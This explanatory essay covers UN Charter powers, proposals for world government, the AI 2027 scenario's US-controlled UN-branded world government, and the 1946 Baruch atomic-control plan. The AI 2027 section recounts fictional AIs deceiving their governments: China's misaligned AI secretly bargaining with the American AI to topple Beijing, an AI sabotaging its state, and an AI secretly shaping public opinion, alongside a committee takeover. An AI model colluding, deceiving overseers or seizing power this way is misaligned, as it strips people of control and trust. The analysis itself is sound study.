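# World government under a United Nations name and United States control: precedents, proposals and feasibility

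## What a world government is and how power is divided in the United Nations

A world government is a single authority with binding and enforceable power over all states on at least some matters. None has ever existed. The United Nations (UN), which grew out of a conference of 50 countries in San Francisco in 1945, comes nearest. Its 193 members include almost every state, and its Security Council can issue orders that members are legally required to obey. But the UN is an association of sovereign states, and no single state rules it.

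People who want a world government have mostly hoped either to strengthen the UN or to replace it with something better. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, countries instead join a federal world government that carries the UN's name but that the United States controls. Whether one country could control a body with the UN's name and membership depends largely on what "world government" means and on what the UN's founding treaty, the Charter, allows.

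### World government, federation, empire, dominance and global governance

Writers disagree about how much power a world government needs. *World Government* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with the broad idea of all humanity under one common political authority, then sets out several narrower ones. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, requires states to disarm completely and submit every dispute to a third party's decision. He also requires a global power above them that makes and enforces law, with some form of central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, requires much less. His world state must be able to order and enforce a collective response to threats, but countries could keep their own armies, and no single leader would need to have the final word.

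A definition that includes "at least on some matters" is closer to Wendt's. An authority that controlled only the most dangerous weapons, and left taxes, schools and religion to its members, would still govern the world on that matter. Albert Einstein proposed roughly this in 1946. His world government would have a constitution, the power to settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, and sole control of offensive weapons.

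A federation is a union in which a central authority and its members each hold powers that the other cannot remove on its own. In the United States, for example, Congress cannot abolish Texas, and Texas cannot repeal a federal law. Immanuel Kant used the word in an older sense when he recommended a "federation of peoples" in 1795. He meant a league of free states with no state-like power above them, and the UN is closer to that than to a federation like the United States.

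In an empire, one ruler or state governs others without giving them an equal share in government. Rome is the standard example, and in the fourteenth century Dante described it as part of God's plan for a single monarch over mankind. Dominance by one state is milder, because the other members of an organisation keep their legal standing even though the dominant member can decide or block most of what it does through votes, money, armed force or technology. The United States has long had this position in NATO, where the allies decide by consensus but rely heavily on American forces.

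Global governance means rules and bodies through which states cooperate without a government above them. For example, bank regulators from many countries agree on capital standards in the Basel Committee, and each country then enforces them at home. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a legal scholar who favours such networks, describes global governance as "collective organization and regulation without coercion". *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, finds recent scholars divided between a formal world state and looser systems of this kind.

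These categories overlap. A union can be a federation on paper but so dominated by one member that it is something like an empire for the rest. Kant preferred a league of free states to a union under "a single power which has overruled the rest", and theorists of "international society", a school that studies the norms states share, have worried that world government might disguise imperial ambition. To tell which category an American-run government under the UN name belonged to, one would have to look at its rules on voting, the use of force, withdrawal and amendment. The UN's own rules are the natural starting point.

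### How the Charter divides power

Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members and bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The only exception is for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace.

Members are most visibly equal in the General Assembly, where each has one vote and Tuvalu's counts as much as India's. Decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The Assembly can discuss nearly anything within the Charter's scope, but it can only make recommendations on peace and security. Its strongest power is to approve the UN's budget and divide the cost among the members. A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions can lose its vote.

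The Security Council can give orders to all UN members, which agree under Article 25 to accept and carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes that include the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. This requirement gives each permanent member a veto. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* explains.

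Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. Each of the five permanent members can therefore veto enforcement against itself.

The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can order enforcement. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 allows it to act "by air, sea, or land forces". Members were to supply those forces under Article 43, in which they all undertook to make troops, assistance and facilities available to the Council through special agreements. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of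 the five permanent members, was to direct the forces.

No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The committee reported on the subject in 1947, but the delegations had agreed on only part of the text, according to the United Nations' record of its practice. The Council debated the report that June and July, beginning with the agreed articles. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, blames disagreement among the five permanent members. Since the Cold War, the Council has relied on ad hoc coalitions of willing states. The committee still meets often but has never formally helped to command any forces. Levin thinks the Council could revive the scheme by opening negotiations through a procedural vote, which no one can veto. Permanent members could still veto the use of any resulting force, because a decision to use it under Article 42 would be substantive.

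The UN can bind all its members in law, but it falls short of a world government because it cannot enforce its orders on its own. Enforcement against any of the Security Council's five permanent members requires that member's consent, and enforcement against any other member requires the agreement of all five and troops supplied by other states.

These rules make it easier for the United States to block action than to get it done. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 95 American vetoes up to August 2026, against 162 by Russia and the Soviet Union before it. To pass a resolution of its own, the United States needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. Two of its drafts were vetoed in the autumn of 2026. On September 17, Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the work of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although the vote was 11 to 2 in favor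 with two abstentions, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. On October 30, a draft on Western Sahara also won 11 votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia alone vetoed it. That veto ended a peacekeeping mission that had lasted 35 years.

The General Assembly debated both vetoes, but it cannot reverse a veto. When a permanent member votes against a substantive draft, the draft "automatically fails", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly could use its own authority to preserve some of what the Western Sahara mission did, such as monitoring. That may be right, but working through the Assembly would hardly suit the United States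 if it wanted control, since it has only one of the 193 votes there.

### Why the Charter cannot easily become a constitution

To turn the United Nations into a government under one member's control, its members would have to rewrite the Charter's articles on sovereign equality, domestic jurisdiction, voting and armed force. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly's members (currently 129 of 193) must adopt an amendment. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes. China or Russia could therefore block the change, as could the US Senate, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting.

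The General Assembly can expel members that refuse only if they have "persistently violated" the Charter's principles and the Security Council recommends expulsion. A permanent member can veto that recommendation. Suspension also requires a Council recommendation, which is subject to the same veto.

Article 109 appears to offer a way around the veto. The members can hold a general conference to review the whole Charter if two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council vote for it. No state can veto that decision, and each state has one vote at the conference. Haner (2026), in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, argues for using Article 109, saying that the smaller powers accepted the veto in 1945 only because they were promised a review within ten years, and that this promise was broken. However, the article guaranteed only that a proposal for a conference would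 come before the Assembly at its tenth annual session, where a simple majority and any seven Council votes would have been enough to call one. The Assembly and the Council took up the question in 1955, but no conference has ever met.

Haner is right that interest has grown. Kazakhstan and The Gambia have endorsed a review under Article 109, and Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged one. At the Assembly's session in September 2025, 148 countries called for some reform of the UN, which is more than the 129 needed. But calling for reform is far from voting for a particular text, and a conference can only recommend changes. Like any other amendment, these take effect only when two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, ratify them. Yokota (2026) makes the same point about the current campaign to enlarge the Council in *Can majority support alone bring about Security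 Council reform?*. The campaign's supporters also complain that five countries already have too much power, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use it to put the United States in charge.

Past amendments to the UN Charter have changed the size of a body or the number of votes required, but none has changed the veto. In 1965 the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, and the majority it needs rose from seven votes to nine. The Economic and Social Council grew in the same year and again in 1973. In 1968 the number of Security Council votes needed to call a review conference also rose from seven to nine.

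Two of the permanent seats have changed hands without any amendment to the Charter. Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, although the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia now holds the Soviet one. The power to refuse belongs to whoever governs in Beijing and Moscow, and a different government might not refuse. But that would be a change in those countries' politics, which nothing in the Charter lets the other members bring about.

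The other legal route is a new treaty among willing states. The UN itself began this way while the League of Nations still existed, and the League dissolved itself in 1946. A new treaty can set its own conditions for entry into force, and it doesn't need China's or Russia's signature. In 1949, Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee had a plan of this kind for a federal union of democracies, which other countries could join as they became democratic until it grew into a "free world government". The Soviet leadership saw the plan as an attempt to strengthen the bloc against the Soviet Union.

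A world government created by a separate treaty would govern only the states that joined it. It would not inherit the UN's membership, and it would have no claim to the UN's name unless the UN's members agreed. Signatories that stayed in the UN would still be bound by Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts their Charter obligations above those in any other agreement. If the new government and the Security Council gave them conflicting orders, they would have to follow the Council. The United States could use its veto to prevent most such conflicts, but it could not cancel Council decisions already in force.

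### Five questions to ask of any such body

How close an organisation or a proposal comes to a world government under one country's control depends on the answers to five questions.

The UN General Assembly votes to admit new members on the Security Council's recommendation, so a permanent member of the Council can block an applicant. Even so, nearly every state is a member. An organization limited to allies is much easier to set up but has a much weaker claim to represent the world.

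The UN combines equal votes with vetoes for five members. Other organisations use weighted voting, in which members hold unequal shares set by money, use, population or agreement. A member's power then often depends on whether it has a blocking share, which is large enough to stop a decision alone. A blocking share is anything above 100% minus the required majority, so if a decision needs 70% of the votes, a member with 31% can prevent it. A country can therefore hold a veto even if the treaty never uses the word and the country cannot pass a proposal alone.

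The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would have jointly directed the forces planned under Article 43 of the UN Charter, but those forces were never created. To enforce its decisions, the Security Council instead depends on states that are willing to send troops, and it may have few means of correcting a state that supplies most of them.

The UN Charter has rules for suspending and expelling members but none for withdrawal. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and returned the next year. The option to leave gives weak members a check on strong ones. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* applies this reasoning to individuals, who could not "vote with their feet" against a government that covered the whole earth. A dominant member can also threaten to leave, since an organisation that relies on its money or army may not survive without it.

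If every change to a world government's terms needs the dominant member's consent, that member may keep its privileges for as long as it wants, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their veto since 1945. If the other members can change the terms without its consent, they can vote those privileges away, so a country strong enough to dominate has much less reason to join.

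## The AI 2027 ending: a world government with UN branding and US control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) narrates the development of AI month by month from mid-2025 and has two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI with goals of its own kills humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI, and countries join a world government that has the UN's name but is under US control.

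Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen and the forecaster Eli Lifland worked on all parts of it. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. At publication in April 2025, the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Their forecasts moved closer to 2027 in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

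### From the Oversight Committee to the world government

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain is running Agent-4, an AI better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, worried about the AI and the company's growing power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, through which company leaders and government officials manage the project together. The two endings diverge when the committee decides what to do about Agent-4. In the slowdown ending it votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and OpenBrain soon retires Agent-4. The first replacements, Safer-1 and Safer-2, reason in English that people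 can read. People can no longer directly follow the reasoning of the later, more capable Safer-3 and Safer-4.

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To win it back, the President closes the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The rivals' leaders cooperate because they get a place in the merged project.

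The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It must approve any change to the AI's written goals and rules, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual. All members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others.

In December 2027 American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government trusts the other and they reach no agreement. Two months later the President chooses to race China for an overwhelming advantage, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Safer-4 is a superintelligence by April 2028, and China has one too by June. In July the two countries agree on a treaty to end the arms race, and both begin to replace their AI chips with new ones that can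 run only AI bound by the treaty. The treaty is popular, and the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, easily wins the presidential election in November.

In the AI 2027 ending, pro-democracy protests spread through China in 2030. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. "Similar events play out in other countries", and international conflicts fade or end in America's favour. Countries then join a "highly-federalized" world government, which has "United Nations branding but obvious US control". AI 2027 describes this government in a single sentence before turning to the settlement of the solar system.

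### The secret bargain and what it does to consent

The public treaty of July 2028 is a decoy for a secret deal between two AIs. While the diplomats negotiate, China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China. It wants to gather resources and do research for ever. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. Safer-4 can also do more or less what it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 will let it replace China's government with an American puppet state in return for a few percent more of the resources.

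Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, which seems to give both countries almost everything they want.

Since neither AI trusts the other, they jointly design Consensus-1, an AI that must enforce the treaty above all else, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. The new chips run only Consensus-1 (or, in a later passage, any AI that complies with the treaty), and the two countries install them at the same pace under international monitoring. Appendix P explains why neither side would then cheat. If a country broke the deal with 30% of its chips replaced, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. It could hide some data centres, but once most of its chips were running the new AI, that AI would be bound to find and expose them. The system that China's leaders install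 enforces the AIs' secret bargain as well as the public treaty.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that countries "join" the world government, which suggests consent. China's leaders, however, consented to a peace treaty that concealed a plan to remove them. The White House knew this, and its diplomats had warned in June that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned, but the Chinese suspected a ruse. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can disown a treaty if another party obtained its consent by fraud or by corrupting its representative. Bribing China's negotiating AI with a share of outer space looks like both. But the right would be useless here, because Consensus-1 would go on enforcing the bargain and the Chinese government is gone by 2030.

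A new Chinese government joins the world government. Its voters elected it and may well approve of joining, but the superintelligences on both sides had spent years planning the coup that made the election possible. The same is presumably true of the other countries where "similar events" take place.

Some countries might join freely. In the scenario, basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty even in the developing world by 2029, so countries have good reason to stay close to the one with the best AI and a lot to lose by refusing. The AI Futures Project concludes that a race to superintelligence ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", but a small country facing an American robot army might find it hard to tell the last two apart.

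American voters do not make a fully informed choice either. They elect the Vice President partly because of the decoy treaty, and the version of Safer-4 they use has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI.

### Who controls the United States

"US control" describes this arrangement only loosely, because in 2028 the AI answers to the ten to twenty members of the Oversight Committee, perhaps half of them business executives. The AI Futures Project calls the ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover" in its short summary of the scenario.

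In Appendix V, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee can't hold this much power for long without interfering in democratic politics. People would eventually realise how powerful it was and demand control for elected institutions. The committee would then have to give up its power or use its AI to subvert democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both futures plausible and don't estimate how likely either is.

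The committee is more likely to give up power if its members disagree. Some might want power widely shared, and they could tell Congress or the press if their colleagues were plotting to keep it. Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the armed forces opposed it. But a divided committee could not turn the AIs against Congress, and some members might not want to defend the undemocratic side in public. Control could then pass to Congress and perhaps, in time, to the public.

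In the other future, the committee keeps its power because enough members are ambitious or afraid to give it up. Powerful people may have broken the law on their way up, and superintelligent investigators could find out once those people lost their protection. The AI could also offer the committee a very safe way to seize power, without violence and perhaps with a show of democracy. The members could then probably secure their rule indefinitely.

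Kokotajlo and colleagues think this struggle would mostly be over in 2028, because Safer-4 could already predict it. If they are right, who will run the world government is settled about two years before countries join it.

Even the more democratic future may give only Americans a vote. Congress answers to American voters, and Appendix V does not discuss votes for anyone else. In March 2028 the committee members ask whether the AI should serve all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid answering. A Nigerian or a German could therefore live under a world government in which a foreign committee or legislature held the real power.

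### A forecast of what success might look like

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend any of this. In Appendix W, they remind readers that the scenario is a forecast and reject many of the actions in both endings. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment and is their best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Their own plan, published in July 2026, calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

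The slowdown ending is a forecast of how things might go if they go well. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Lifland told AXRP that the team had also tried to write a safer version that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

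Lifland also said that he and his co-authors had tried to get the most important points right but had to fill in many details they knew were individually unlikely. The UN-branded government looks like one of those details. AI 2027 gives no reason to expect it more than, say, a network of treaties or an American empire that doesn't use the UN's name.

### How likely is the whole chain?

The world government comes at the end of the story, so it depends on nearly everything that happens before it. AI 2027 argues for some of these conditions at length and asserts others without argument.

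| Condition | What the authors argue | What they only assert |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains a clear lead | It has far more computing power, and a merger concentrates it | The rival companies' leaders accept the merger |
| The American AI is aligned | Researchers can read the early models' reasoning, correct their training and use each model to check the next | A few months of trial and error are enough |
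| The committee holds together and behaves fairly well | Members can monitor one another and fear betrayal | Enough of them want a fair election |
| China's AI is misaligned, weaker and willing to deal | DeepCent has less expertise and cannot afford to slow down | Beijing never discovers the bargain |
| The treaty holds | Replacing chips step by step makes cheating dangerous | Both governments accept a system that their AIs designed |
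| China's government falls peacefully | Its own AI sabotages its response to protests | Nobody fights back, and elections follow |
| Other countries join under the UN's name | No argument | They join |

Long appendices support the early conditions, but these conditions have also drawn the most criticism. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admires the scenario as a whole but finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Harms argues that a country that stopped to rebuild its AI would fall behind, and that if both countries paused, some developers would take their models abroad. Harms also expects both governments to cheat, and thinks Donald Trump would probably seek a third term and that the resulting split could wreck cooperation with China.

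AI 2027 partly addresses cheating and flight. AI research needs enormous numbers of chips, and the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, so small secret projects could not keep up with the big monitored ones. This is reasonable, but it does not protect against a government that cheats on a large scale before the new chips are in place, and it does not address American politics. Harms sees nothing in this world that would keep its political balance stable, and AI 2027's main answer is that enough committee members choose to behave well.

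The treaty's enforcement also depends on solving alignment first. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in Appendix P that nobody can yet build an AI that reliably carries out a treaty. They think building one will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence, because anyone who can make an AI follow a written set of goals and rules can also make it follow a treaty. That seems right, but it means two of the seven conditions depend on the same unsolved problem.

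In both endings China's AI is misaligned, and the American takeover depends on that misalignment. If DeepCent-2 were loyal to Beijing, it would have no reason to betray its own government. The two countries might still agree on a jointly designed AI, but China would have bargained on its own behalf, and any world government that followed would probably have two dominant members.

The AI Futures Project explains that Congress and the courts fail to stop the AI project partly because they are too slow, and slower progress would give them more time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the figure to about 75% in July. However, Lifland and colleagues estimated from the evaluator METR's figures that by November, the speedup AI gave to AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

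Because all seven conditions must be met, the outcome can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. If, for illustration, each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been met, the chance of all seven would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With 90% for each condition it would be about 48%, and with 70% about 8%.

These numbers are invented, and the conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one separately and multiply the results. An aligned American superintelligence with half the world's computing power would make the later steps much easier. If the first four conditions each had an 80% chance, and the last three each had a 95% chance once those four were met, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 35%. The calculation also covers only one route to an American-run world government. China might surrender openly, for example, so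 such a government is more likely than this particular scenario.

### What the ending leaves blank

"Countries join" could mean all countries or only most of them, and AI 2027 does not explain whether a country could stay out. Russia resents America's lead in early 2028 and hints at "strategic countermeasures", but the scenario does not explain how a state with thousands of nuclear weapons comes to accept American control.

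The AI 2027 ending also doesn't describe voting or courts. American control could rest on a majority of votes, on a veto or simply on the AI and the robots. "Highly-federalized" suggests that the members keep many powers, but it is unclear what would stop the centre from taking them away. A court could rule against Washington, but someone would have to enforce the ruling, and the committee or its successor controls the strongest force on Earth.

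AI 2027 also leaves the legal form open. The permanent members' power to block amendments to the UN Charter would be less of an obstacle than it is today, because China's government, which would have refused, has fallen, and "similar events" might have replaced Russia's. Britain, France and the US Senate would still have to agree. "Branding" perhaps fits a new organisation that takes over the UN's name better than it fits an amended Charter.

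Members might or might not be free to leave the world government, but the underlying treaty would be much harder to escape. Consensus-1 puts that treaty above any later order, and the scenario leaves open whether even the United States and China together could change it. The treaty also binds the United States, which has to respect DeepCent-2's share of outer space.

Lifland has since told AXRP that superintelligence might let people build technologies that could end the world and that nobody could defend against. Preventing this, Lifland said, would probably take much more global governance than exists today. This is an argument for rules that bind every country, and it would support a body under shared control and one under American control equally.

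## Plans of the 1940s and 1950s to give the United Nations binding power

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would take over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority's controls were working. It had to put its terms in writing, and the Soviet Union refused them. AI 2027 doesn't explain how a country with such a lead would persuade others to join a world body.

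Some people wanted to go much further and turn the whole UN into a federation. By 1949 they had considerable support in the US Congress. In 1958 two American lawyers published a complete draft of a new Charter, with figures for seats, disarmament and police.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. The committee gave the drafting to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants believed that the American monopoly couldn't last and that no military defence against the bomb was in sight.

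Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out the consultants' plan for an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, do all the mining and refining, and build and run the plants that made material fit for bombs. The consultants rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. Much of the work needed for peaceful atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended.

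Under this arrangement, anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the law, whatever the reason, so inspectors would have to find the mine but not prove what it was for. The consultants thought a secret programme would be hard to hide, because getting from ore to a bomb took a long series of large and unusual projects.

Countries and companies could still do the safer work under licence. They could run small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and in time generate electricity. The Authority would lease them fuel in a form that was hard to turn into a bomb. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger.

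The Authority would have no real army. Instead, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposes spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. They would also have time to respond, since the report estimates that the government would need a year or more after the seizure to make a militarily important number of bombs. A UN guard at the gates would be "little more than a token". The Authority would therefore give its members a clear warning and leave any fighting to them.

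The consultants suggested much less about who would control the Authority. They wanted it to have an international staff, and they wanted some UN body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", to oversee it. They proposed no voting rule because they expected governments to negotiate one.

### Baruch's penalties and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme and added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 14, 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission for a treaty with fixed penalties for five offences: illegally holding or using a bomb, illegally holding or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence.

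Baruch also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing their own punishment, but only for atomic offences: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The argument was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate in the Council could use up most of that time.

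*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the penalties because they thought them unworkable. The consultants had treated punishment as a political question and left it out of their report. Wu also writes that in 1945 American officials had wanted a veto of their own, because they would not let the UN order American troops into a war without American consent. A year later they were offering to give up the veto in atomic cases. They were giving up little, since they expected any violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

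Without the veto, seven of the Security Council's eleven members could have voted to punish a country. Nine of the eleven voted for the American plan that December. The United States would still have had only one vote, but in those years it could usually find six more, which the Soviet Union could not. The plan would therefore have given the United States a form of control that no treaty stated, but only while it kept a friendly majority.

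However, friendly governments that would vote for a report might not have voted for a war, and punishing a great power would probably have meant war whether or not it had a veto. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* similarly objected in December 1946 that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. Baruch's clause would have added little to anyone's safety, and it gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse, because the veto was part of the bargain that had founded the UN a year before.

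### Who had to move first

The American plan would have come into effect in stages. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium and thorium, then take over production plants, and finally deal with explosives. The United States would release its knowledge in the same order, disclosing how to build the bomb last. In its letter accompanying the report, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States need not stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when the Authority began work. Baruch promised that production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once an "adequate system for control" was in operation, but he gave no date.

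Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko (1946), proposed nearly the opposite order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. Each would pass laws to punish violations by its own people. Meanwhile, two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways to make sure everyone complied.

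| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and controls uranium and thorium everywhere | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| Middle steps | The Authority takes over plants, and the United States shares more knowledge | Countries destroy existing bombs within three months |
| Last step | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries set up a system of control |
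| Who bears the early risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Under the American order of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and hand over its uranium at the start, which would have crippled its bomb project. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs and could have made more. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assured its American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic ...".

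The Soviet sequence would have exposed the United States in the same way, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could know whether another country was building them. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a very large army. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power.

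The trust each side was asking for can be expressed as a probability. Suppose a country gains G if both sides keep an agreement, loses L if it moves first and the other side cheats, and believes there is a probability p that the other side will keep its word. Moving first is worthwhile only if pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If being cheated would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the country needs to be more than 90% sure that its rival will keep its word. These numbers are only an illustration, but neither Washington nor Moscow was anywhere near that confident in 1946.

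Small steps can help because each one puts less at risk. They work best when both sides give up something comparable at every step. In AI 2027, the United States and China can replace their chips at the same pace because both have them. In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union could offer access to its territory and a promise not to build bombs, but it was hard to judge how much of this should be exchanged for each American bomb.

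According to Wu, Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because a timetable drawn up in Washington would give the plan a "made-in-America stamp" and imply distrust of other countries. They gave in because Acheson's committee insisted and someone else would otherwise have done it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show Americans where they would stand if another country double-crossed them.

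Each side could believe that waiting would improve its position. The United States could insist on its terms because a Soviet refusal would leave it the only nuclear power for a while. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Soviet leaders knew more about their own progress than the Americans did, and the closer they were to a bomb, the less reason they had to give it up for a place in a system the United States had proposed.

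### The vote of December 1946

In July, Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said in a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Under the Soviet plan, the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but each permanent member would keep its veto.

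Moscow's position shifted that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to describe the change. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained in October that his country appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Molotov also accepted that these bodies could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

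The US Department of Energy's official history *Negotiating International Control* calls the talks a debate "in name only" in which neither side showed any inclination to change its position. That is a little too strong, given what Stalin approved. But the Soviet Union never agreed that an international body should own its mines and plants, and it wanted any inspectors to work within the Security Council's system, where it had a veto.

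On December 30, ten of the commission's twelve members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the result a triumph for the American plan. That triumph was limited to the commission, which could only make recommendations. Gromyko repeated that day that punishment without a veto would violate the Charter.

The Security Council sent the plan back for more work in March 1947, and by May 1948 the commission admitted that it was deadlocked. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, which it could do because the veto Baruch had tried to limit still applied. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not make it binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, and the commission was dissolved in 1952. The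 International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was a much weaker body and never had the monopoly that Lilienthal's consultants had wanted.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the offer was never acceptable to Moscow. In October 1946, according to the Wilson Center, Molotov condemned the plan before the General Assembly as a device for maintaining the American atomic monopoly. The same month, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

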